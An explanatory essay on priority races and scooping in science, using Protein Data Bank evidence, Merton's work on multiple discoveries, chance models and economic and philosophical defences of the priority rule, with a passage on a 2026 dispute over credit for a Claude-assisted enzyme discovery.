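# Priority races and scooping in science and their effect on research quality

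## What a priority race is

In science, priority means recognition as the first to make a finding public. A priority race occurs when two or more teams work independently towards the same result at the same time. A team is scooped when a rival publishes that result while the team's own project is still under way. The order of finishing matters because of the priority rule, the convention that credit for a finding goes wholly or mostly to whoever publishes it first. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described this system in 1957, and the history of science includes many disputes over priority, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over calculus.

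Credit matters so much because basic research rarely yields anything to sell. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein treat credit as scientists' motive in place of profit. "Academic careers are built on reputation," Hill said in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), and a researcher who wants a university salary needs colleagues to recognise their discoveries as new.

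Rewarding scientists for being first may also encourage careless work. In the nineteenth century, Darwin complained that the custom of naming a species after whoever described it first put a "premium on hasty and careless work" (quoted in Hill and Stein's 2025 paper *Race to the Bottom*). This complaint is hard to test because outsiders can seldom tell whether two teams were after the same result, when each began, or how well each did the work. Outsiders can find all of this out in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules, because researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB).

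### One structure, two teams

A protein is a chain of a few dozen to several thousand amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Scientists have long known how to read the order of the amino acids, but working out the shape is much harder. Most of the shapes in the archive come from X-ray crystallography.

Hill and Stein illustrate the process with two proteins from a soil bacterium. Cytochrome P450cam is an enzyme that oxidises camphor, and putidaredoxin is a smaller protein that supplies the enzyme with electrons. Biochemists wanted to know how the two fit together. One team at the University of California, Irvine, and another at Leiden University set out to find the answer.

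The first step is to grow a crystal. A single protein molecule is too small to observe directly, so the researcher turns a concentrated solution of the protein into a solid in which the molecules repeat in a regular lattice. RCSB PDB's *Crystal structure of the electron transfer complex of cytochrome p450cam with putidaredoxin*, the entry for the Leiden structure on the website of the archive's American branch, lists the conditions used: a drop hanging over a solution of ammonium sulfate, at pH 7.5 and about 16 degrees Celsius. Finding conditions that work is mostly trial and error and can take longer than all the later steps combined.

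The researcher then puts the crystal in the beam of a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The planes of atoms in the crystal diffract the X-rays into a pattern of spots. Larger and more uniform crystals give better patterns, so a team can get better data by going back to improve its crystals, but this takes time. The collection date is the day of this measurement. The copy of the Leiden entry at PDBj, the archive's Japanese branch, lists a collection date of 3 February 2012, at the SPring-8 synchrotron.

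The researcher uses the spots to compute an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons in the crystal lie, and builds a model of the atoms to fit it. In the next stage, refinement, the researcher simulates the diffraction pattern that the model would produce, compares it with the real one, adjusts the model and repeats. An experienced crystallographer may need hours or weeks for this, and there is no fixed stopping point. Hill and Stein stress that the researcher has some discretion in deciding when the model is good enough. A team in a hurry can therefore save time in at least two ways, by settling for the first usable crystal and by ending refinement early.

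When the model is ready, the team deposits it in the PDB together with the experimental data. The deposit usually happens around the time the team sends a paper to a journal, because since the late 1990s most journals have refused to publish a structure that is not in the archive. The archive keeps the model private until release, and under the rules of the partnership that runs it, even the journal's reviewers cannot get the coordinates from the archive before then (wwPDB, 2024). Authors can ask for immediate release, but few do. RCSB PDB's *Releasing Structures on Hold for Publication* reports that about 88 percent of 2018 deposits were held until publication. When the paper appears, the archive makes the structure public in its next weekly update. The day of that update is the release date, typically two to six months after the deposit.

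Here are the two teams' records for the camphor enzyme and its partner. The dates and journals come from Hill and Stein. The resolutions (the finest detail the X-ray data can show) come from the Leiden entry and its Irvine counterpart, RCSB PDB's *Crystal structure of Cytochrome P450cam-putidaredoxin complex*.

| | UC Irvine | Leiden |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray data collected | 14 September 2012 | 3 February 2012 |
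| Structure deposited | 27 March 2013 | 3 April 2013 |
| Structure released | 19 June 2013 | 21 August 2013 |
| Journal | *Science* | *Journal of Molecular Biology* |
| Resolution in ångströms (lower is better) | 2.15 | 2.50 |

Leiden became the scooped team on 19 June 2013, when the archive released the Irvine structure. Until then neither team had priority, although Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine and deposited its structure only a week after Irvine did. The Leiden paper was still under review, and the team added a passage to the conclusion noting that Irvine had found a position for putidaredoxin "essentially identical with ours".

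This case illustrates a race well, but it is a poor example of the harm that races may do. Irvine took six and a half months to go from collecting data to depositing its structure, while Leiden took fourteen, yet Irvine's data are sharper. Leiden may have spent some of the extra time determining the structure a second time, in solution rather than in a crystal, which its paper also reported. A single pair is weak evidence either way, so studies in this field compare thousands of structures.

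### Scoops, copies and checks

A scooped team did the work itself and would have had the result anyway, whereas a plagiarist takes someone else's work and presents it as new. "Scooped" as used here therefore carries no hint of theft, though it sometimes does in everyday speech. Scooping also differs from replication, in which the second team knows the published result from the start and repeats the work to check it.

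These cases can look alike in the archive because each leaves a later deposit of a protein that is already there. The dates help to separate them. In their main analysis, Hill and Stein count project B as scooped by project A if the archive released A before B and B's team had already deposited its structure when A came out. The second condition excludes teams that began after reading about A, including those doing ordinary replications. It also means that B's team had completed its structure before it could see A's. Leiden meets this condition because it deposited its structure eleven weeks before the competing one was released.

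The rule is deliberately narrow. A team has also been scooped, in the ordinary sense, if a rival's structure appears after the team collects its X-ray data but before it deposits a model. But that team can still read the rival's paper, borrow from it and change its plans, so Hill and Stein analyse such cases separately.

Hill and Stein write that no other user of the archive can see that a deposit exists before its release. But the archive's wwPDB policy, at least in its November 2024 version, is to list unreleased entries with their titles and authors unless the depositors ask it to suppress them. If the same practice held in earlier years, an attentive rival could have learned that another team was working on the same structure, though not what the structure looked like. It is therefore safe to assume that both teams solved the structure independently, but the assumption that neither knew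 of the other is a little weaker than Hill and Stein make it.

A priority race is also different from what newspapers call the "AI race", in which companies compete for customers and revenue and governments for military advantage. Kellogg Insight conflates the two when it groups "the present-day race to master AI" with Darwin's hurry to publish. Scientists in a priority race compete for credit, which a team receives only once it has disclosed its discovery. A company can profit for years from a method it never discloses, and an army may prefer to keep its capabilities secret. Patent races fall in between, because the inventor must disclose the invention but the reward is profit. That reward is mostly absent for protein structures, since patents on them were rare even before 2013, when the United States Supreme Court ruled out patents on naturally occurring products.

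### Why proteins make good evidence

Whether races harm research depends on how they affect its quality, which is easy to confuse with importance. Quality here means how well a team carried out a project. Potential is how much attention the project can be expected to earn, judged before it starts. In early 2020, anyone in the field could have seen that the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 had very high potential, and the first paper to describe its structure has since gathered more than 10,000 citations. A blurred model of the spike would have had the same potential but low quality. A meticulous model of an obscure bacterial enzyme would be high-quality work with little potential.

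In most fields, the only available measure is the citation count, which combines a project's potential with the quality of the work. The PDB makes it possible to measure them separately. The archive uses the data that researchers upload to calculate or independently check quality scores for each structure, such as resolution, and these scores do not depend on how much interest there is in the protein. To measure potential, Hill and Stein predict citations from facts that a researcher could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, its organism, and the number of papers that already discussed it.

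Two other features make it possible to find the races. First, projects in structural biology are discrete. A team sets out to solve the structure of a known protein, and it either has a model or does not. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage may come out within months of each other and differ so much in method and setting that neither scoops the other. Second, the archive groups proteins by the share of their amino-acid sequence that they have in common, so a computer can identify identical targets. Hill and Stein count two proteins as the same target if they fall in the same group at 50 percent similarity or above. A threshold this low is reasonable because a solved structure is a great help in solving its close relatives, and their results on the effects of being scooped are similar when they require a 100 percent match.

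The dates then show which projects overlapped and how long each took, though the record of duration is incomplete. A project's maturation period is the time a team works on it before making it public. The archive records this period only from when the crystal goes into the X-ray beam, so it omits the months or years spent growing crystals.

Another advantage is that the archive also covers teams that lose the race. Scooped projects often go unpublished, so a study of published papers would miss them, but a deposited structure generally becomes public even if no paper follows. Hill and Stein describe this release as automatic after one year. Under the archive's 2024 rules, the authors choose at that point between release and withdrawal, and they can also withdraw earlier, provided no publication describing the entry has appeared. A count of released structures would miss any that scooped teams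 withdrew, so the archive's record of failures is very good but incomplete.

Findings about priority races in structural biology may not carry over to fields that work differently. Questions in structural biology have one right answer, and its researchers are secretive even by academic standards, because each structure is expensive to obtain and easy to imitate once known.

### The argument in six premises

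Together, Hill and Stein's two studies support a chain of five claims about competition for priority. A sixth claim, which is not theirs, extends the chain to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend.

1. Groups converge on the same result. If they seldom did, a team would have little reason to fear being beaten.
2. The first gets most of the credit. The more evenly a field divides credit between first and second, the less a team gains by winning.
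3. Teams therefore hurry. This depends on what researchers believe about the danger, and a team that overestimates it will rush all the same.
4. Hurried work is worse. It need not be, if a team gains its speed from longer hours or more staff and leaves out none of the checks.
5. The damage is costly to repair. Improving a protein structure usually takes a whole new experiment. In a field where a reader could correct the error in an afternoon, haste would cost much less.
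6. Crowded alignment subtopics share these features. A subtopic, in this sense, is a line of alignment research narrow enough that two teams can produce the same result. No archive sorts alignment projects by target or scores their quality, so the evidence for this premise has to be of a different and weaker kind.

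## Multiple discovery and how common it is

For over a century, sociologists have collected cases in which separate groups reached the same result. They call a finding a multiple if two or more people or teams made it independently, and a singleton if only one did.

The best-known early collection of multiple discoveries is *Are Inventions Inevitable?* by the Columbia University sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), which lists 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They argued that an invention becomes likely once its parts exist and enough people know about them. "Given the railroad and electric motors," they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Six men claimed to have applied electricity to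 the railway independently.

Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 cases shows that multiple discoveries happen but not how common they are, because they did not count the discoveries in the same sources that were made only once. The list also mixes races with coincidences that unfolded more slowly. In most of the cases the discoverers succeeded within the same decade, as Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* notes, but ten years is long enough for one project to finish before the next begins.

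Many of the older cases are famous because the discoverers quarrelled. Newton and Leibniz fought over credit for calculus until Leibniz died. In 1712 a committee of the Royal Society found in favour of Newton, who was the society's president and had largely written the committee's report himself. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray. According to a passage by Brian Potter reprinted in (Roughly) Daily, the lawsuit that followed cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour in 1879.

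Disputes over priority in multiple discoveries became rarer over time, perhaps because scientists learned to expect rivals. For *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961), Robert K. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples. The discoverers or their allies had fought over priority in 92 percent of the cases from before 1700, but in only 33 percent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. A historian who finds multiples by looking for disputes will therefore miss more of the recent ones.

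Biographers can also understate how much scientists cared about priority. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) suggested as a rule of thumb that when a biographer says a scientist cared nothing for priority, a priority dispute will probably appear a few pages later. One biographer described the surgeon William Halsted as indifferent to priority. About twenty pages later, Halsted complains in a letter that he had anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years.

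### Merton's claim about singletons

Merton drew a stronger conclusion than Ogburn and Thomas had. "All scientific discoveries are in principle multiples," he wrote in the 1961 paper (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so singletons need a special explanation. He argued that many singletons are multiples that publication cut short. When one team publishes, its rivals stop work, and the record shows one discoverer where there would have been two or three.

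He had several kinds of evidence. The eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and others later rediscovered them. Some scientists reported dropping a project when they read that someone else had finished it. Scientists also behaved as if they expected others to have the same ideas. For instance, they left sealed, dated notes with an academy so they could later prove when they had an idea.

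The structure of DNA fits this account well. The double helix is credited to one team, James Watson and Francis Crick, who published it in 1953. But Merton (1968) points out in *Behavior patterns of scientists* that Watson's memoir describes a race for priority and years of competition between the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and the California Institute of Technology. Linus Pauling, the rival at Caltech, had already published an incorrect structure, and after the Cambridge paper he had no reason to look for the right one.

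As a statement about every discovery, Merton's argument is unfalsifiable because it fits any evidence. If two teams make a finding, it is a multiple. If only one does, a defender can say that the others stopped, and if nobody can find a trace of the others, that they stopped early or were about to start. The words "in principle" make the claim even harder to refute, because they make it about what would have happened if the first discoverer had failed.

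Researchers can, however, test a weaker claim, that when most singletons appeared, other researchers were working toward the same discovery. Such rivals leave traces in notebooks, grant applications and, in structural biology, the Protein Data Bank. Initially overlooked discoveries offer another test. Rivals won't stop work because of a paper they haven't noticed, so if Merton is right, somebody should make the same finding again. This happened with Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, which he published in 1866 to little attention and which botanists arrived at again in 1900.

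But examples like Mendel's are a biased sample, because historians usually learn that a forgotten paper was ahead of its time when somebody later repeats the finding. Papers whose findings nobody repeated are probably still forgotten. A fair test would start from a random set of neglected papers and check how many of their findings were later repeated.

By 1963 Merton was writing more cautiously that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions. Nobody had yet identified these conditions well, because historians know which scientists solved a problem but usually not which scientists tried and failed. If two of only three people working on a problem solve it, the next capable person will probably solve it too, but if two of five hundred solve it, the discovery could easily have been missed. Both cases look the same on a list of multiple discoveries.

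### When two discoveries are the same

Merton's critics also doubted that the people on these lists had discovered the same thing. The historian Thomas Kuhn's *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959) examined a standard example. Between 1830 and 1850, a dozen men grasped some essential part of the idea that energy changes form but is never lost. Julius Robert Mayer, a German physician, started from the colour of his patients' blood in the tropics. The Englishman James Joule measured the heat that friction and electric currents produce. Kuhn concluded that each man had found some of the elements from which physicists soon afterwards put the theory together, but that they had not all discovered energy conservation itself.

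Economists raised similar doubts. Don Patinkin, in *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983), argued that a scientist has discovered something only if it is the main point of the work, not a passing remark that looks important in hindsight. By this test, the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, who was mainly trying to explain business cycles, did not anticipate Keynes's *General Theory*, though many people have said he did. Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that lists of multiple inventions treat a whole class of machines as if it were one invention.

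The steamboat illustrates Schmookler's point. Ogburn and Thomas named five men as its claimed inventors, including the Marquis de Jouffroy, who ran a boat on the Saône in 1783, and Robert Fulton, who ran one on the Hudson in 1807. Their boats count as the same invention if it is described as "a boat driven by steam", but as separate inventions, each with one inventor, if the description includes the design of the engine and paddles. Anyone compiling a list can therefore make multiples common or rare by describing inventions more loosely or more precisely.

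This objection seriously weakens the old lists, but it does less to weaken the idea that scientists race. In a race, two findings count as the same if publishing one takes away most of the credit for the other, and members of the field decide when that happens. On Kuhn's reading, Mayer and Joule did not say the same thing, but they and their supporters fought over priority for years. They evidently thought they were competing for the same credit.

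Some discoveries still count as multiples even when they are described very exactly. In 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France each made aluminium by passing a current through alumina dissolved in molten cryolite. Kelly lists this, the liquefaction of oxygen and the stereochemistry of carbon (the arrangement of a carbon atom's bonds in space) as cases in which the discoverers succeeded within about a month of each other.

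*Idea Twins* (2020), by the innovation researcher Michaël Bikard, describes a way to find simultaneous discoveries by computer, relying on scientists' own citations to identify which findings match. The program looks for pairs of papers by different authors that came out at about the same time and that later papers repeatedly cite together in the same parentheses. An author who writes "(Smith 2001; Jones 2001)" after a single claim is treating the two papers as sources for one finding. When hundreds of authors do this independently, it suggests that scientists consider the two papers to be the same discovery.

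Bikard wanted to use the twins as a research tool. If a university and a company make the same discovery, for example, any difference in what happens to it afterwards is unlikely to come from the discovery itself. The method is less suited to measuring how common races are, because it finds only pairs in which both teams published and both got credit. It misses races in which one team gave up when its rival published.

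### How many multiples chance would produce

Another objection is that multiples, though real, do not show that discoveries are inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples will have two or three hands on them, and some will have none. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed this idea into a theory of scientific creativity in which chance plays the main part.

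The mathematics is simple. Suppose there is a fixed stock of possible findings and that successful attempts fall on them at random, without affecting one another. If each finding receives λ successful attempts on average, the probability that a given finding receives exactly *k* of them follows the Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

When λ is 1, the probabilities of no successful attempt and of exactly one are both 0.368. Scientists therefore make 63 percent of the possible findings. They make 26.4 percent of the possible findings more than once, so 42 percent of the findings they make are multiples. When λ is 2, they make 86 percent of the possible findings, and 69 percent of those are multiples.

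Price compared this model with Merton's data. For 1,000 possible findings with an average of one successful attempt each, the model produces 264 multiples, which happens to be the total in Merton's collection.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

This is a close match for such a crude model, at least up to four discoverers. The model also weakens the argument that multiple discoveries show that discoveries are inevitable, because 42 percent of the discoveries in it are multiples even though scientists never make 37 percent of the possible findings. For example, six people may have invented the electric railway while nobody invented some other machine that was equally feasible.

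However, the match is weaker evidence for chance than it looks. Merton's collection contains no singletons and no findings that nobody made, so the model's two largest groups can't be checked against it. The remaining counts fall as the number of discoverers rises, but many other models would predict the same pattern. The collection also favours well-known cases, so its proportions may be wrong.

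The chance model also doesn't rule out that scientists converge on the same findings. It assumes that many people are looking for the same limited stock of findings, which is close to what Ogburn and Thomas believed. It leaves out any tendency to crowd around the best ones. The model predicts about one case with six or more discoverers, but Merton counted 11, which suggests that some crowding took place.

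When scientists crowd into fashionable topics, the same amount of successful work produces fewer discoveries and more races. Suppose half of the possible findings are fashionable and receive 1.9 successful attempts on average, while the other half receive 0.1. The overall average is still 1, but scientists make only 47 percent of the possible findings instead of 63, and 60 percent of those they make are multiples instead of 42.

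Another simplification in the model is that everyone carries on after the first success. If rivals stop when somebody publishes, as Merton thought, a count of published papers will understate how many teams were on the way to the same result.

Merton thought that duplication in research is often not wasteful. Agencies that fund only one team per problem might avoid duplicates but end up with no solution, and a finding that several people make is less likely to be wrong or to go unnoticed. He proposed looking for the best amount of redundancy, the point beyond which another attempt adds little to the chance of success. In the simple Poisson model, raising the average number of successful attempts per possible finding from one to two adds another 23 percent of the possible findings. Raising it from two to three adds less than 9 percent, and by then 84 percent of discoveries are multiples.

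Merton expected duplication to be most useful for hard, basic problems. He conceded that it may well be wasteful for routine ones, which anyone who works on them seriously will solve.

### Two modern counts

Better data have since produced two figures that seem hard to reconcile at first. Hill and Stein found that about 8 percent of newly solved protein structures were in a late-stage race, meaning that both teams had deposited their structures before the archive released either. This figure excludes structures from structural genomics consortia, which solve proteins for general use and publish few papers about them. In *Competition in Science* (1974), the sociologist Warren Hagstrom reported that nearly two thirds of about 1,700 academic scientists surveyed in the United States said someone had beaten them to publication at least once.

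Most of the gap could arise because one figure is per project and the other is per career. If 8 percent of projects end in a race and half of the racers lose, the chance of losing is 4 percent per project. A scientist who takes on 25 such projects then has a 64 percent chance of losing at least once (1 − 0.96^25), close to Hagstrom's result. The risk varies a great deal between projects, so this calculation shows only that the two figures are compatible.

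Hill and Stein's count and Hagstrom's survey also measure different events. The count leaves out anyone who gave up while growing crystals or whose rival published before the deposit. Hagstrom's respondents could include those losses and decide for themselves what counted as the same result, and a scientist who reads a similar paper may be quick to feel beaten. His survey covered mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, whose problems are often less clearly separated than proteins are.

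The 8 percent figure is therefore best read as a minimum for how common races are in structural biology, and Hagstrom's figure as a measure of how many scientists remember losing one. Both support the idea that groups converge often enough for researchers to worry about it, but not Merton's view that nearly every discovery has a rival close behind. Merton could argue that rivals for the other 92 percent dropped out before they had anything to deposit, but the archive can't be used to check this because it has no record of them.

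### What counts as independent

A multiple discovery requires discoverers who worked independently, which can be hard to judge because scientists in the same field read the same papers and often know each other. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace are the classic example of this difficulty. In 1858 Wallace sent Darwin an essay from what is now Indonesia that set out evolution by natural selection. Darwin had written up the same theory in 1844 but had not published it. His friends Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker arranged for Wallace's essay and extracts from Darwin's manuscripts to be read together at the Linnean Society in London that July.

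Darwin and Wallace had already exchanged letters, and in 1857 Darwin told Wallace that he had been working for almost twenty years on how species differ. Both had read Thomas Malthus on population and credited him with suggesting the struggle for existence. Ogburn and Thomas would expect such shared reading behind any multiple discovery. The discovery still counts as independent because neither man got the result itself from the other. Darwin's letters to Wallace did not reveal the mechanism, and the 1844 manuscript, which Hooker had read years before, shows that Darwin did not get it from Wallace.

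A dispute that began in September 2026 is harder to settle. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, credits its model Claude with discovering a system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system, whose function is not yet known, has three parts: an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a long row of repeated DNA sequences that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system on which much gene editing relies.

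Anthropic stated that Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 copies of the model searched for about 21 hours until one found the repeats and filed a report for human review.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. The Irish Times also ran the New York Times report of his objection, under the title *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to a summary of the report in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre said he had first seen the enzymes in 2022 and his group had identified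 the accompanying RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

The dispute is again partly about whether the discoveries are the same. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's study, reports that a 2021 paper on the genome of one of these viruses had identified the enzyme and proposed an RNA that goes with it, but had not described the repeats or the partner gene. Anthropic bases its claim to novelty on those two parts. Mestre says the overlap with his group's work is complete, and in an interview published in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he spoke of the same genes in the same viruses. Outsiders cannot check this yet because his group has not published.

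In an email to CNN that Scripps News quotes, Mestre suggested two reasons the discovery might not have been independent. Information about his work may have reached the model in training, or people at Anthropic may have supplied more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. He finds the second more plausible, but says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work.

If Anthropic's biologists steered the search, they deserve more of the credit and Claude less, but the company and the Copenhagen group still reached the result separately. This would be an ordinary multiple discovery in which Mestre's group was scooped. The discovery would stop being independent only if Mestre's unpublished findings reached the model. Anthropic denies that they did, saying that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team has no access to them,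 The Insider reports.

The available evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the discovery was independent. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that the session transcripts show Claude finding the system by reading the DNA directly. They also gave the same sequences to seven Anthropic models. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90 percent of attempts, according to Infobae. A model given the right stretch of DNA therefore seems to need no hint. But all seven models came from the same company, and transcripts cannot show what a model learned in training.

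In the week of the announcement, another team, which included Stanford researchers, posted a preprint on similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, Infobae reports. The team had used a model trained only on DNA, which makes it less surprising that two other groups could reach the same result separately. To check whether they did, an outside investigator would need dated copies of Mestre's drafts and a record of what went into Claude's training.

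## The priority rule and the case for it

When two groups reach the same result separately, scientists mostly follow the priority rule in dividing the credit. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, the philosopher Strevens (2003) states a strict version, in which whoever makes a discovery first gets all the reward, however close others were to making it. A milder version, in which the winner gets only most of the credit, is more accurate, since Hill and Stein found that races in structural biology are not winner-take-all. Most theoretical arguments use the strict version because it is easier to reason about.

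Scientists can also disagree about whether credit should go to the first person to make a discovery or the first to publish it. Newton had worked out his version of calculus by the mid-1660s, but Leibniz published his in 1684, years before Newton did. Scientists today usually go by the date of publication.

Under the strict priority rule, Irvine gets all the credit for solving the structure of the camphor enzyme and its partner, and Leiden, which lost the race, gets none. A field could reward its members in other ways. If colleagues gave credit for effort, Leiden would probably have earned more, because it spent longer on its data and also solved the structure in solution. If they gave credit for quality, Irvine would have won by a modest margin, because its data were sharper. They could also credit each team for what its work added. Irvine's gave biochemists a slightly sharper structure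 nine weeks sooner, and Leiden's gave them independent confirmation.

### Merton's explanation

In his 1957 paper *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, Merton asked why scientists fight over priority so often. He doubted that vanity was enough to explain it, because some of the discoverers at the centre of these disputes were modest, and bystanders with nothing to gain often did the fighting. In the 1780s, for example, other people did much to draw James Watt and the reclusive Henry Cavendish into a quarrel over who had first found that water is a compound.

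Merton concluded that the bystanders were defending a norm. Science exists to extend knowledge, so scientists prize originality above almost everything else and treat recognition for being first as proof that a colleague has done the job well. Withholding that recognition is therefore an injustice, and colleagues may object to it even when the victim does not. Friends and compatriots are hardly neutral, so their involvement is weaker evidence for a norm than strangers' involvement would be, but it does show that the discoverers' vanity can't be the whole explanation for the disputes.

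Merton also described recognition as the only property a scientist keeps in a finding. Once the finding is public, anyone may use it without asking or paying. The discoverer can still expect credit from others, through citations and prizes or, in rare cases, by their naming it after the discoverer, as with Boyle's law and Halley's comet.

Scientists also value modesty, which makes many of them uneasy about claiming this property. Darwin told Lyell in 1856 that he rather hated the idea of writing for priority, but would be vexed if somebody else published his theory first. Merton traced fraud, plagiarism and priority disputes to the emphasis on originality, according to the overview *Merton’s sociology of science*.

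Merton's account explains why scientists care about being first, but it doesn't justify giving the first team most of the credit. A profession could prize originality and still divide the credit equally between two teams that were both original. Defenders of the priority rule therefore need to show that it does some good.

### Hidden effort and open results

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David made a case for the priority rule, first in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) and more fully in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). They started from the problem that funders can't easily observe effort. Suppose a crystallographer spends three years trying to grow a protein crystal and fails. The funder can't easily tell whether the protein was impossible to crystallize or the crystallographer was idle. If the funder pays for time spent, an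 idle scientist earns as much as a hard-working one, so it makes sense to tie at least part of the reward to results.

This is a good reason to reward results, but not to reward only the first one. A scooped team that has finished its structure has shown that it did the work, just as the winner has. Rewarding runners-up is still risky, because once a finding is public, anyone can claim to have been about to make it. A funder who rewarded such claims would attract false ones. This problem is smaller in structural biology, where funders can use deposit dates to settle such claims.

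The argument for rewarding only the first team depends more heavily on another premise, that making the same discovery again adds little. Unlike a loaf of bread, a protein structure can be used by everybody at once. Strevens also relies on this premise, holding that the priority rule especially suits cases in which any success after the first brings society little extra benefit. He considers such cases characteristic of science.

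Dasgupta and David's remaining premise concerns disclosure. A finding does the most good when everyone can use it, but a discoverer who gives it away can no longer sell it. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) write that people in technology deal with this by treating knowledge as something to own and trade, while people in science treat it as a public good. The priority rule gives scientists a reason to disclose their findings, because they can get credit only by publishing. Stephan and Levin (1996) likewise write that scientists' interest in priority goes a long way towards solving the public-good problem, since it encourages them to share information quickly.

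A scientist might try to get credit for a result while keeping the method secret. A contribution to the National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information in the Public Domain* (2003) explains that this tends to fail because colleagues consider results from undisclosed methods less dependable, closer to "magical performances" than to reliable knowledge. However, scientists have not always insisted on disclosure. In 1610 Galileo claimed a discovery about Saturn by circulating an anagram that nobody else could read. The priority rule brings findings into the open only if the field refuses to give credit for sealed notes and anagrams.

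The priority rule also encourages disclosure only once a team is ready to publish. Until then, a team that wants to be first has good reason to hide its progress. Crystallographers, for example, publish their structures but guard their projects closely. A team may even want to hide that it has succeeded, because, as the National Academies volume points out, knowing that something can be done helps others find out how.

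### Ten scientists and two methods

The philosopher Kitcher (1990) offered a different defence in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, noting that a community can do badly even when each of its members makes a sensible choice. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to show that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. Most geologists reasonably gave up on continental drift, but a few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it, which was fortunate because the theory turned out to be broadly right.

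Kitcher made the point with an invented story that recalls the search for the structure of DNA. Chemists want to know the shape of a very important molecule, and they can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so everyone uses it. They are still working on the problem, because only model-building could have solved it. The chemists in a neighbouring country are "ruthless egoists" who care only about winning the prize for finding the structure. Some of them take up model-building because fewer competitors are using that method.

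A small example shows how this works. Ten scientists want to solve one problem, and each chooses method A or method B. If *n* of them work on a method, its chance of success is

A: 0.8 × (1 − 0.5^*n*)  B: 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^*n*)

Method A is twice as likely to succeed as method B with the same number of workers. Each extra worker helps less than the one before, and the chance of success never rises above 0.8 for A or 0.4 for B. With *n* workers, the chance is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), one of the forms Kitcher used, where *p* is the method's upper limit and *k* is set so that each new worker halves the remaining gap to it. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumed that the two methods could never both succeed. In this example, they succeed or fail independently.

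If all ten choose A, they have a 0.80 chance of solving the problem. If eight choose A and two choose B, A has a 0.797 chance of working and B has a 0.30 chance. The problem stays unsolved only if both methods fail, so the chance of solving it is 1 − 0.203 × 0.70, or 0.86.

Suppose the people working on the first method to succeed share a prize equally, and that when both methods succeed, each is equally likely to be first. With eight people on A and two on B, the A group wins whenever A succeeds, except in half of the cases in which B also succeeds. Its chance of winning is 0.797 × (1 − 0.15), or 0.68, and each member's expected share is an eighth of that, or 8.5 percent of the prize. The same calculation gives the following figures for other splits.

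| Scientists on A and B | Chance of solving the problem | Expected share for each scientist on A | Expected share for each scientist on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 79.9% | 8.0% | none there |
| 9 and 1 | 83.9% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 85.8% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| 7 and 3 | 86.6% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| 6 and 4 | 86.7% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

When all ten are on A, anyone who moves to B raises their expected share from 8 to 12 percent. Once one person has moved, a second gains by following, going from 8 to 9 percent. A third would lose by moving, dropping from 8.5 to 7 percent. Neither of the two on B would gain by going back, since their share would fall from 9 to 8 percent. The group therefore settles at eight on A and two on B, whatever split it starts from.

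The community's chance of success rises by about six percentage points, even though nobody in the example is trying to help the community. The best possible split, six and four, would add only one more point. Kitcher concluded that a thirst for fame, which people often see as a distraction from science, can make a scientific community more successful than a group of high-minded truth-seekers would be.

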